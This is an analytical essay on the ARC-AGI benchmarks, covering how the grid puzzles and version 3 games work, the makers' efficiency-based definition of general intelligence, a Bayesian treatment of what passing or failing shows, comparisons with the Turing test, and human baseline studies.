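# Necessary but not sufficient: what solving ARC-AGI would show about general intelligence

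## What ARC-AGI tests and how its makers define general intelligence

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 as a collection of small visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, now builds new versions, runs prize competitions on them and verifies the scores of commercial AI models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's, but there are several competing definitions, including the foundation's own.

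The foundation holds that a system must be able to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles to be a general intelligence, but that a system that solves them may still not be one.

In a July 2025 interview, Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said of the first version that "we do not claim this is AGI", because the puzzles test learning inside one narrow domain. He also said that AGI has not arrived as long as anybody can find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. After version 3 was released in March 2026, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for it, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that near-perfect scores on that version would not mean that AGI exists, but that while it remains unsolved one can be "very confident" that AGI does not. The phrase "necessary but not sufficient" comes from Summify's *How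 Intelligent Is AI, Really?*, a machine-made summary of a 2025 interview with the foundation, which applies it to perfect scores on every version. The phrase may be the software's rather than the speaker's, but it agrees with what Kamradt and Donkers said.

### A grid puzzle and a game

A task in version 1 or 2 consists of coloured grids, each with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours. The solver sees a few example pairs, usually about three, each made up of an input grid and its output grid. The solver then gets a test input and has to produce its output grid.

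In a simple task, the first example input might be a black grid with two light-blue L shapes, each made of three cells. The output is the same grid with a dark-blue cell added in the notch of each L, completing a two-by-two square. In the next example the Ls lie elsewhere and face other ways, and again a dark-blue cell fills each notch. The solver compares each input with its output to see which cells changed, then looks for a rule that fits every pair. "Complete each L to a square" fits them all, while "colour the third cell of the second row dark blue" might fit one pair and fail on the next. The solver then applies the rule to the test input and fills in the whole output grid, where a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Nobody tells the solver the rule. Kamradt describes the format as teaching a mini skill in the question and then asking for a demonstration of it.

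Version 3 replaces the grids with short video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, though the controls that work vary by game. An AI model receives a short prompt saying that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action. It has to find out what the keys do, what the objects on the screen are and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

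The player starts by experimenting. If pressing a key shifts a small block by one cell, the player probably controls that block. If another press leaves the block where it is, against a grey line, the line is probably a wall. If the level ends when the block touches a particular shape, the player has its first evidence of what the goal was. The opening level is deliberately easy and serves as a tutorial. In one public game, a player pressing keys at random would win the opening level about once in 355 tries, which the designers accept. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned earlier. Every game has at least six levels and more than one mechanic. In a public game called vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about fifty. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time,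 a measure the foundation calls action efficiency.

The games' unfamiliarity matters a great deal. Kamradt told Push to Talk that in early tests a language model would misidentify the game as Battleships or Pac-Man and could not correct the mistake.

### What each version added

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* presents the first version as a response to the state of AI in 2019, when deep learning (training large neural networks on many examples) did very well on narrow tasks but badly on anything unforeseen. Chollet made the 800 public tasks himself. Each has its own rule, so memorising the solution to one doesn't help with the others, and three examples are far too few for the statistical pattern-matching that neural networks do well.

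Version 2, from March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the new tasks draw on three things that AI systems did poorly on in testing. Some tasks contain shapes that act as symbols for instructions. Others combine several interacting rules, or have a rule that applies differently depending on the context. The designers also wanted tasks that resist brute force, which had won the first competition on version 1 in 2020. The winning program searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

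The foundation also began to test people systematically. It tried out 1,417 candidate tasks on 400 people, with nine or ten people on each task, and kept a task only if at least two people had solved it in two attempts or fewer. This is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of version 2, which means only that every task has some human solvers. The average participant scored 66%, as Kamradt told Scientific American, and it took the pooled answers of five to ten people to cover all the tasks. He also said in that interview that the average human can do these tasks, but a month earlier, in MLOps Community's *Greg Kamradt* (2025), he had said that the foundation is careful to make no claim about the average human and has a "capable" one in mind. The earlier wording fits the data better. The foundation's figures for the time people need also differ, from 2.3 minutes per task in the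 2025 post to about five minutes in the 2026 paper. Both are several times the half-minute that the paper reports for a task in version 1.

Neither grid version could test behaviour over time. A grid task presents all the information at once and requires one answer, and Kamradt complains that such formats leave no room for planning, exploring or working out the goal. Version 3 was released in March 2026, after a preview in July 2025, to address this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists four abilities that its games test: exploration, modelling (turning observations into a picture of how the environment works), goal-setting, and planning with execution. It traces only modelling back to the earlier versions.

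The foundation set up an in-house studio and hired eleven developers to produce 135 games. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. To check for overlap within the collection, the designers considered whether one program could solve two games. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and it stayed in the collection only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it.

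### Intelligence as efficient learning

The puzzles are based on a definition of intelligence that Chollet published along with the first of them in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. As reproduced in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the definition is that a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", which must be assessed "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty".

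- *Skill-acquisition efficiency* is how much new ability a system gains for the resources it uses up in gaining it.
- The *scope of tasks* is the range over which somebody measures this. A system might learn board games very efficiently and everything else badly, so a claim about intelligence always needs a range attached.
- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a kind of task before it meets one. In a person some of this is inborn. In a machine it is whatever the developers put there, by hand or by training.
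- *Experience* is the new, relevant information that the system takes in while it learns the task, such as examples or practice games.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the distance between the situations a system has practised on and those it then has to handle. If the exam questions are near copies of the exercises, there was little to generalize.

Chollet's paper expresses this as a formula, the core of which is generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. By this measure, if two systems reach the same skill at a task, the more intelligent is the one that started with less knowledge, practised less and had to generalize further.

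ARC Prize argues that skill alone is not a measure of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can push a system to almost any level at a given task. The result then reflects their effort and budget. Kamradt's example is the board game Go. He reckons that he could teach a person to play at a basic level in about six hours. The program that beat the best human players was far more skilled than that person would be, but it had trained on an enormous amount of data and could not then learn English.

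The benchmarks measure only part of this definition. In the grid versions, every solver gets the same few examples, so the experience a task supplies is constant and the number of correct answers can stand in for efficiency. Version 3 measures efficiency directly, but only by counting actions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system would use sparingly, then folds them all into the action count, a choice it calls "opinionated". Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so a model that computes for an hour before each key press can get the same score as a person who glances at the screen, although the foundation does report the cost of each run next to its score. Nobody can quantify the priors a model brings from its training, so the makers address them through the benchmarks' design instead.

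### Limiting what a solver can bring along

The tasks in all three versions of ARC-AGI rely only on what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, meaning notions that humans have at birth or acquire very early, with hardly any teaching. For version 3, the designers list what a solver may need to know: that objects hold together and persist, that things can be symmetrical or lie inside other things, that objects fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Its games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures of things like keys and flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

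ARC-AGI's puzzles avoid language so that very different kinds of solver can be compared fairly. A question in written English would disadvantage a person who knows no English, or an AI system that hasn't been trained on a lot of text, and neither one's failure would reveal much about its ability to reason. ARC-AGI aims to test what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with new problems, rather than crystallized intelligence, which rests on accumulated knowledge.

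Simple content is no protection, however, against a solver that has already seen the answers. Hence the secrecy. The foundation divides its tasks into three kinds of set:

- Anyone can look at the *public* tasks, practise on them and train a system on them.
- The *semi-private* tasks serve to test commercial models. These run on the computers of the companies that own them, so the tasks have to pass through those companies' interfaces, and the foundation accepts a small risk that some leak.
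- The *private* tasks decide the prize competitions. Competitors hand in their code and the foundation runs it on its own machines.

Version 1 has 800 public tasks (half of them for training), 100 semi-private tasks, which the foundation added in mid-2024, and 100 private tasks. Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public set's purpose changed along with its share of the total. In version 2, the makers matched the difficulty of the evaluation sets so that a result on one would predict the result on another. In version 3, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, and the public games mainly show people what the benchmark looks like.

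The makers of ARC-AGI showed that a program can get a perfect score on public tasks without learning anything. They released one that gets 100% on every public game of version 3 by replaying the recorded moves of human players. This doesn't work on hidden games, because there are no recordings to replay. Keeping tasks hidden is less effective against a developer who trains a system on large numbers of home-made puzzles that resemble the hidden ones.

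### What the makers mean by AGI

Chollet defines intelligence as a matter of degree, with no threshold at which it becomes general. The foundation uses human intelligence as the threshold, reasoning that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* defines an AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, using no more resources than they do. This definition requires both breadth and efficiency, and a system could have either without the other. The foundation's web page gives a shorter definition, a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, which only implies breadth.

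Kamradt also uses what he calls an observational definition, under which AGI is here when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. This definition is practical because people can apply it without measuring efficiency or agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

ARC Prize contrasts its definition with a popular one, on which AGI is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It calls that a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, today's reasoning models can automate a field of work wherever the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check the results. Companies could go from field to field, paying for the data and building the checks each time, until they had automated most paid work. The result would be AGI on the economic definition but not on the makers', because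 each new skill would have taken far more resources than a person needs to learn it. Conversely, a machine that could learn any trade as fast as an apprentice would meet the makers' definition before it had done any paid work. A reader who thinks of AGI in economic terms may wonder why solving puzzles on coloured grids should be a requirement.

The makers' definition of AGI is close to their description of success on version 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from the preview period, says that we can declare AGI when an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. The later paper says that a system beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency on games it has never seen, averaged over the private games. The two statements measure efficiency differently. They also differ in scope, because the benchmark covers one family of small games while the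 definition covers everything a human can learn. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, are modest about the scope of the series, which they describe as a measure of generalization from a few examples, "a core aspect of intelligence". The case for denying that a pass proves AGI depends mostly on how much of intelligence lies outside that aspect.

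## What a pass and a fail would each show

Here, a system passes a test if it scores at or above some threshold under stated conditions, and fails if it scores lower. If passing is necessary for general intelligence, every general intelligence would pass, so a system that fails can't be one. If passing isn't sufficient, at least one possible system would pass without being a general intelligence.

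The two claims are consistent because all general intelligences pass, and so do some systems that aren't general. Other proposals for testing AGI have the same structure. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) sets out its own requirements and treats failure on any one of them as enough to rule AGI out, but doesn't treat meeting them all as enough to establish it. The paper also discusses the risk of false positives, where specialised systems pass without having general intelligence.

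A test can be necessary for general intelligence without a pass showing anything. Any AGI that runs on a computer needs a working power supply, so a machine without one can be ruled out, but having one is no evidence of general intelligence, because every pocket calculator has one too. A useful test must also be hard enough that systems without general intelligence usually fail it. Language models, for example, did badly on version 1 of ARC-AGI for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

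Whether such systems usually fail depends on the threshold. According to the same post, simple brute-force enumeration scored up to 50% on version 1. That would have passed a threshold of 40% but failed the 85% that the foundation requires for its Grand Prize. A higher threshold excludes more systems that lack general intelligence, but it may also exclude some that have it. On version 2, where the average participant scored 66%, a threshold of 85% would exclude a lot of people.

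### How far a pass should raise the estimate

Suppose someone gives a new model a 5% chance of being a general intelligence before seeing its score. If that estimate is good, about 50 of every 1,000 such models are general intelligences and 950 aren't. All 50 pass, given that passing is necessary for general intelligence. If 10% of the others can pass too, they add 95 passes, and a model that passes has a 50 in 145 chance of being a general intelligence, or about 34%. If half of the others can pass, they add 475 passes, and the chance is 50 in 525, or only about 9.5%.

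The general rule is a special case of Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. When every general intelligence passes, it reduces to:

P(general, given a pass) = P(general) ÷ P(pass)

P(general) is the prior, the probability before the test that the model has general intelligence. P(pass) is the probability that the model passes, whether or not it is general. It equals the prior plus *f* × (1 − prior), where *f* is the share of non-general systems that would pass. For three priors, the table gives the probability that a model that passes has general intelligence.

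| Non-general systems that would pass (*f*) | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the power-supply test) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 1% | 50% | 84% | 96% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *f* for any version of ARC-AGI, and a prior for general intelligence depends heavily on how a person defines the term.

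The numbers are easier to compare as odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A pass multiplies the odds by 1 divided by *f*, so if *f* is 10%, they become 10 to 19, which is the 34% in the table. The test contributes only this multiplier, which is the same for everyone who accepts the same *f*. A sceptic with a prior of 1% and an enthusiast with a prior of 20% can therefore agree about how good the test is and still disagree, after a pass, about whether the model is a general intelligence.

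In every row of the table, passing is necessary but not sufficient, and how much a pass should change someone's mind depends on *f*. A pass on the power-supply test should change nobody's mind, but a pass on a test that only one non-general system in a hundred could pass should raise a person's confidence that the system is general from 5% to 84%. Someone told only that a pass isn't proof can't tell which kind of test it is.

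ARC Prize's announcements say that a high score doesn't prove AGI, but they also make large claims about what it does show. In December 2024, after OpenAI's model o3 did well on version 1, ARC Prize wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", and in the same post that everybody's intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. In September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on version 3 in one of two test set-ups, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeated that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", but described the model as a "step-function change" in capabilities. These claims are consistent, since a result can be strong evidence of a jump in ability and weak evidence of AGI. But neither post gives an estimate of how likely a non-general system was to get such a score. With a prior of 5%, a pass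 would raise the probability of AGI to about 6% if four in five non-general systems could pass, and to about 60% if one in thirty could.

### Treating the lack of proof as a lack of evidence

A pass shows something even though it isn't proof of general intelligence. Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from a benchmark result commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". Here the argument would be that a general intelligence would solve the puzzles, this system solved them, and so it is a general intelligence. That is invalid because there may be other ways to solve them. In his example, you can't tell from missing cookies who took them. Similarly, a perfect exam paper doesn't show whether the candidate knew the subject or had seen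 the answer key.

He is right about proof, but it doesn't follow, as he concludes, that benchmarks are of "no value" for inferring that general intelligence produced the answers. Missing cookies are good evidence against a child who was alone in the house all afternoon. An exam result is good evidence of knowledge if the examiners kept the answer key locked away. In both cases the rival explanations are unlikely, which is what a small *f* means. The foundation's hidden tasks are meant to make *f* small too. Whether they do is an empirical question that a general point about logic can't settle.

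The estimate of *f* also depends on which systems a person counts. The relevant ones are non-general systems that are as large as the candidate, had as much training and had developers who were trying as hard to do well. Counting every computer program in the world would make the share that could pass version 3 practically zero, and a pass would look like near-proof, but only because nearly all programs are things like spreadsheets and printer drivers, which were never candidates for general intelligence. The share among comparable systems is larger, and it probably grows as developers get to know a benchmark. The same score could therefore be strong evidence in the month of a benchmark's release and much weaker evidence two years later.

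Estimates of *f* will also be uncertain, so a pass affects opinions of the test as well as the model. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that 1% or 50% of non-general systems could pass, and has the same 5% prior for general intelligence as before. After a pass, the probability of general intelligence rises to about 17%. The probability that the test is the easy kind, which half of non-general systems could pass, rises from 50% to about 90%, because passes are much more common on easy tests. So people who decide after a high score that the benchmark was easier than they had thought may be reasoning correctly rather than moving the goalposts, provided they already had doubts about its difficulty.

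It is harder for people who had no such doubt. In the spring of 2026 Donkers, the game developer, told Push to Talk that he expected only a system from "a completely new paradigm" to saturate version 3, stressing that this was his personal belief and not the foundation's position. He thought that systems trained on enormous amounts of data mostly recombine what they have memorised and wouldn't be able to learn an unfamiliar game as they played. If such a system passed, anyone who shared his view would have to conclude either that it is much more capable than they had thought possible for a system of that type, or that memorising and recombining works better on these games than they had thought. A guess at *f* is much more informative if people write it down before the test, because the second explanation would be a convenient one to choose after seeing the score.

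### Why a fail may not be final

In the calculation so far, we assumed that every general intelligence passes. If so, a fail reduces the probability that a system is generally intelligent to zero, whatever the prior and however many other systems pass. Few real tests are that reliable, because a capable candidate may misread the instructions, be unable to use the interface properly, or fall just short of a demanding threshold.

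Suppose that a general intelligence passes only 90% of the time, while 10% of non-general systems still pass. Of the 1,000 models, 5 of the 50 general intelligences and 855 of the 950 others now fail. The chance that a model that fails is a general intelligence is therefore 5 in 860, or about 0.6%. That is much lower than the initial 5%, but it isn't zero. If a general intelligence passes only half of the time, the chance after a fail is about 2.8%, which is still more than half of the initial estimate. A pass also becomes slightly weaker evidence. With a 90% pass rate for general intelligences, it raises the estimate to 32%, compared with 34% in the original example.

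The foundation's strongest claim is about fails, so it depends on how close that pass rate is to 100%. Donkers's claim that one can be "very confident" there is no AGI while version 3 remains unsolved fits a rate of 90% or more, but the word "necessary" strictly requires 100%. A fail also counts only against the system that took the test, whereas "we don't have AGI" is a claim about every system in existence, including any that its developers have never submitted.

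Kamradt told Push to Talk that he loves the falsifiable claim the foundation makes with ARC-AGI, which is that humans can do these problems and AI cannot, so we don't have AGI. He added that one day this will no longer be true. A pass would falsify the premise that AI cannot do the problems, but it wouldn't falsify the conclusion or show that AGI exists. To falsify the requirement that a general intelligence be able to solve the puzzles, somebody would have to find a system that fails them but that people accept as a general intelligence on other grounds.

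Even after a system passes, the foundation can deny that it is AGI by pointing to a failure elsewhere. The December 2024 post gave o3's failures on some very easy tasks as the reason for thinking it wasn't AGI. If every general intelligence could do those tasks, then failing them shows that o3 wasn't AGI, however many other tasks it solved.

### Turing's test has the reverse logic

The best-known test, the Turing test, works the other way round. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The person helps the interrogator, while the machine tries to pass for human. Turing asked whether any imaginable digital computer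 would do well.

Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that it would lose the imitation game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and didn't try to refute it, but replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". He therefore treated passing as sufficient for his purpose and failing as inconclusive. ARC-AGI is intended as a necessary but not sufficient test, so failing it would show that a system lacks general intelligence, but a system that passes might still lack it.

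On the standard reading, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing meant that doing well in the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He therefore wasn't defining thinking, since a definition would need both conditions. He said as much in a 1952 BBC broadcast: "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions a 2020 paper by Floridi and Chiriatti that takes the opposite view, calling the test necessary but insufficient, and remarks that they must have had a quite different test in mind.

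In 1981, Ned Block published a famous counterexample to the idea that intelligent behaviour is logically sufficient for intelligence. He imagined a creature that looks human but gets all its behaviour from a huge look-up table, with a stored response to everything that could happen to it. It would talk exactly as a person does but, in Block's opinion, have "all of the intelligence of a toaster". If such a creature is conceivable, passing ARC-AGI doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

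However, nobody could build such a look-up table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation that a table for a conversation of fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries. Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, reports that Turing's remarks in the 1952 broadcast suggest a similar answer, that the storage doesn't exist and that even if it did, the machine would take years to reply. One conceivable impostor is enough to refute the claim that passing is logically sufficient for intelligence, but a machine that nobody can build adds nothing to *f*. ARC-AGI is more vulnerable to this objection because the program that replays recorded human moves on the public games of version 3 is a small look-up table that already exists. Ruling out look-up tables would not be enough for either test, because there may be other ways to imitate intelligence that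 somebody could build.

Turing's test can also be read as a way of gathering evidence of intelligence. James Moor, as Proudfoot quotes him, held that a machine passing a rigorous version of the test would give us "sufficient good evidence" to infer that it was intelligent, though later evidence could overturn the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the test as probabilistic. A machine that succeeds in many long games against skilled interrogators has a much stronger claim to intelligence than one that succeeds in a single short game, and with enough games the chance of a lucky success becomes as small as one likes. In ARC-AGI, more hidden games also make a lucky pass less likely, but they don't rule out a shortcut that works on games of this type in general.

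Proudfoot rejects the reading of Turing on which success in the imitation game is evidence of intelligence. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", which we apply to a thing partly because of how we react to it. If so, she argues, there is no observer-independent fact for the game to be evidence of. Even if she is right about Turing, her argument doesn't apply to ARC-AGI, whose makers define intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring skills. That efficiency doesn't depend on how observers react, so it makes sense to ask how much evidence for it a score provides.

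The distinction between proof and evidence also helps with a puzzle that Stuart Shieber addresses in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2008). Most philosophers think that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence. Yet Shieber writes that if a machine did pass a full version of the test, refusing to call it intelligent would seem to show nothing but "our orneriness". The two views are consistent if impostors, machines that pass without being intelligent, are possible but very unlikely. For ARC-AGI, it is easy to accept that impostors are possible, and the disagreement is about whether they are very unlikely.

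Turing and the makers of ARC-AGI differ less than their wording suggests about what a pass is evidence for, but they disagree sharply about what a fail shows. Critics have called Turing's test chauvinistic because an intelligent being might live too differently from us to converse with us, or might refuse on principle to pretend to be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is beside the point, since Turing never claimed that only a good player can be intelligent. The makers of ARC-AGI do claim that solving their puzzles is necessary for general intelligence, so they can't give that reply to someone who thinks a general intelligence might be bad at coloured grids.

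## Whether every general intelligence must solve the tasks

Someone who thinks that a general intelligence might be bad at coloured grids disagrees with the makers' definition of AGI, because the requirement follows from that definition in three steps:

1. A general intelligence can acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
2. Humans can solve ARC-AGI tasks the first time they see them.
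3. So a general intelligence can solve ARC-AGI tasks the first time it sees them.

The argument is valid if solving an unfamiliar puzzle counts as acquiring a skill, and Kamradt's description of each task as a mini skill suggests that the makers think it does. Step 1 has to mention efficiency because otherwise a system could meet the definition by first practising on a million similar puzzles, and the argument would not show that it could solve a puzzle on first sight.

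Step 1 is a stipulation. Humans are the only known general intelligences, and one example can't show that all general intelligences would have the same abilities. A being that could learn chemistry in an afternoon but never learn to solve grid puzzles would not be an AGI by the makers' definition. Anyone who would still call it a general intelligence has to reject step 1, because the reasoning that follows is valid.

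Step 2 is a claim about people, so researchers can check it, but it's ambiguous. "Humans can solve these tasks" might mean that every human can, that a typical human can, or that for each task someone can. The data support these claims to very different degrees.

### How many people solve the tasks

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, recruited 1,729 people to try version 1 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. Most of them got five tasks picked at random from either the training set or the harder evaluation set, which each contain half of the 800 public tasks. They had three attempts at each task and no time limit, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right. About ten people tried each evaluation task. On average, people solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three, compared with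 76.2% of the training tasks after three.

These averages depend on who took part and how motivated they were. Participants got $10 regardless of their results, plus a possible $1 bonus, so they had little reason to persist with a hard puzzle. About a quarter of those given evaluation tasks dropped out early. The average on those tasks falls to 55.9% if we assume the dropouts would have failed everything they left undone, and rises to 68.9% if we assume they would have solved it all. LeGris and colleagues accept that different pay, time pressure or participants could have changed the result.

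Individual results varied a lot. On the evaluation set, 33.8% of participants solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had been equally good, with a 64.2% chance of solving each random task, only about 11% would have solved five out of five and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Dropouts probably explain only some of the difference, since solving all or none is more likely with two tasks than with five.

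Few people have tried the private tasks of version 1. Chollet and colleagues report that two testers scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. These results are weak evidence of how a typical person would score, since ARC Prize describes people who can solve over 97% of version 1 as at the higher end of the intelligence distribution.

The published human averages for version 2 depend on what the researchers counted. The 66% Kamradt gave in his interview is the share of attempted test grids that people solved, among the tasks that made it into the benchmark. ARC Prize also reports 62%, which includes tasks it later rejected, and 75%, which is an average by task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the research, puts the average individual at 60%. All of these probably understate what people can do. The makers counted any look at a task lasting more than five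 seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a puzzle and moved on was recorded as failing it. Participants also earned $5 for each task they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 people, although the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the number as 486. Participants had one chance at each game. Across all 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players completed the easiest game, r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, most players didn't finish. The hidden games are harder for both people and AI, so the completion rate there is probably lower.

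Many of the players who didn't finish had still learned a lot. The ten most successful players of bp35 all completed at least six of its nine levels. But in ka59, three of the ten players didn't complete any levels. Some people gave up early. The makers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes.

| Version and tasks | People in the study | Average success | Tasks with at least one solver |
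|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public evaluation set | 946 | 64.2% in three attempts | 98.8% |
| 2, final evaluation tasks | 407 | 66% of attempted test grids | 100% |
| 3, public games | 458 | 42% of plays | 100% |

The human figures for ARC-AGI versions 2 and 3 cover everyone in each study, including people who tried tasks that the makers later rejected.

The two figures of 100% in the last column follow from the makers' rule that at least two people must have solved each task. About ten people tried each task, so a task could pass even if few people can solve it. A game that only one person in twenty could finish would still have about a 9% chance of being finished by at least two people out of ten. The makers tested 414 candidate games for version 3, so a few such games may have passed.

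### An average person would fail at 85%

A requirement to solve the tasks needs a threshold, and the best-known one is the Grand Prize's 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the 2024 competition offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks of version 1, and that no team claimed the prize. An average person would also fall short of 85%. The competition counts a task as solved if either of two answers is right, so the closest human figure is the average of 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues found for two attempts. Their participants tried the public tasks, and the private ones seem to be harder. Even with three attempts and the most generous assumption about dropouts, the average is 68.9%.

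So if an average person is a general intelligence, scoring 85% isn't necessary for general intelligence. The makers can hardly deny that an average person is one, since they cite the human mind as proof that general intelligence exists. "Necessary" therefore can't mean that every generally intelligent individual scores at least 85%.

The share of people who would pass also matters, because it determines how strongly a fail counts against general intelligence. Reaching 85% on five tasks requires solving all five, and about a third of LeGris's participants solved every task they tried. The share who would reach 85% on a hundred tasks is probably lower, since a perfect run on five can be luck. But suppose a general intelligence has a one in three chance of passing, while 10% of non-general systems pass. Someone who gave a system a 5% chance of being a general intelligence should then lower this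 only slightly after a fail, to just under 4%.

The 85% threshold is a prize rule, and ARC-AGI's makers never defined AGI by it. For version 3 they set a more principled standard, matching human action efficiency on new games. But they calculate the human baseline for each level from people who completed that level, so the standard is the efficiency of a typical solver. In most of the public games, a typical player got stuck at some point and would fall short of that standard.

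### Ways to repair the requirement

ARC-AGI's makers say that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, which is true if it means that at least one person can solve each task. LeGris and colleagues found nearly this result without selecting tasks at all, as 790 of the 800 public tasks were solved by at least one of about ten strangers. On this reading, a general intelligence must be able to do whatever a panel of people can do between them.

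For the argument to stay valid, step 1 has to change in the same way, so that an AGI can acquire any skill that at least one human can. The phrase "any skill a human can" allows this, but no individual person meets this definition. Someone who finishes bp35 in ten minutes may be hopeless at learning languages. The makers could accept this and say that an AGI must be able to learn more than any one person can, but then they can't cite the human mind as an example of general intelligence.

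Pooling results also inflates a panel's score, because the panel gets credit if any member is right and never has to choose which member's answer to submit. In the 2020 competition, the best single program scored 20% on the private tasks, but according to ARC Prize, all the competing programs together solved 49% of them. A fair comparison would be between one person and one system, or between a panel and a pool of systems.

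Another repair is to lower the threshold. If the threshold were the average human score, many people would still fail. One participant in six solved nothing, so no threshold above zero would have allowed everyone to pass, although many of those participants might have solved something on a longer test. Lowering the threshold also makes a pass less informative and a fail more informative.

This trade-off suits the makers when the gap between people and AI is very large. When they released version 3, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. A requirement to score at least a few percent across many games would have excluded every model at the time but very few motivated people. The argument gets weaker as scores rise, and it doesn't work against a system that scores 60% on version 1, which is about what an average person scores.

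The makers could also say that the tasks are solvable in principle. LeGris and colleagues distinguish competence, what people are capable of, from performance, what they do on a given day for a given fee. They argue that human intelligence is in principle capable of solving all the tasks, since nearly every task was solved by at least one person in a group of ten random people. It's plausible that many of those who failed were bored or in a hurry, but the data show only that some people have the competence. Appealing to competence also makes the requirement very hard to test. If a person's failure doesn't count because she was distracted, a machine's failure may not count either, for some equivalent reason. A low score would then no longer rule out general intelligence, as failing a necessary condition should.

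Perhaps the best option is the "capable" human that Kamradt has said the foundation has in mind. An AGI would then be a machine that can learn anything a capable person can, about as efficiently, and capable people seem to score well above 85% on version 1. This makes the requirement defensible, but it also means that failing it would show less. Many people would fail it, so a machine's failure would show that it falls short of a capable person, not that it lacks general intelligence altogether.

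### Failing because of the format

Step 2 is about people looking at coloured pictures. AI models usually get the same grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. ARC Prize says of version 3 that humans and AI received identical information and neither had an advantage. But the same information can be much easier to use in one form than another, so a system might fail because it can't make out the shapes, even if it could work out the rule once it saw them.

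*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main reason AI models that accept images do badly on puzzles of this type. The paper shows one puzzle both as pictures and as lists of numbers, and points out that people would find the numerical version far harder.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested how format affects scores by giving AI models the same puzzles as text and as images. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles, each about a single concept such as "inside and outside". The models had to give both the output grid and the rule in words. OpenAI's o3, on its medium reasoning setting, got 77.1% of the grids right from text and 5.6% from images. People, who saw images, got 73.0%. If the threshold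 for passing were 70%, o3 would have passed with text and failed with images.

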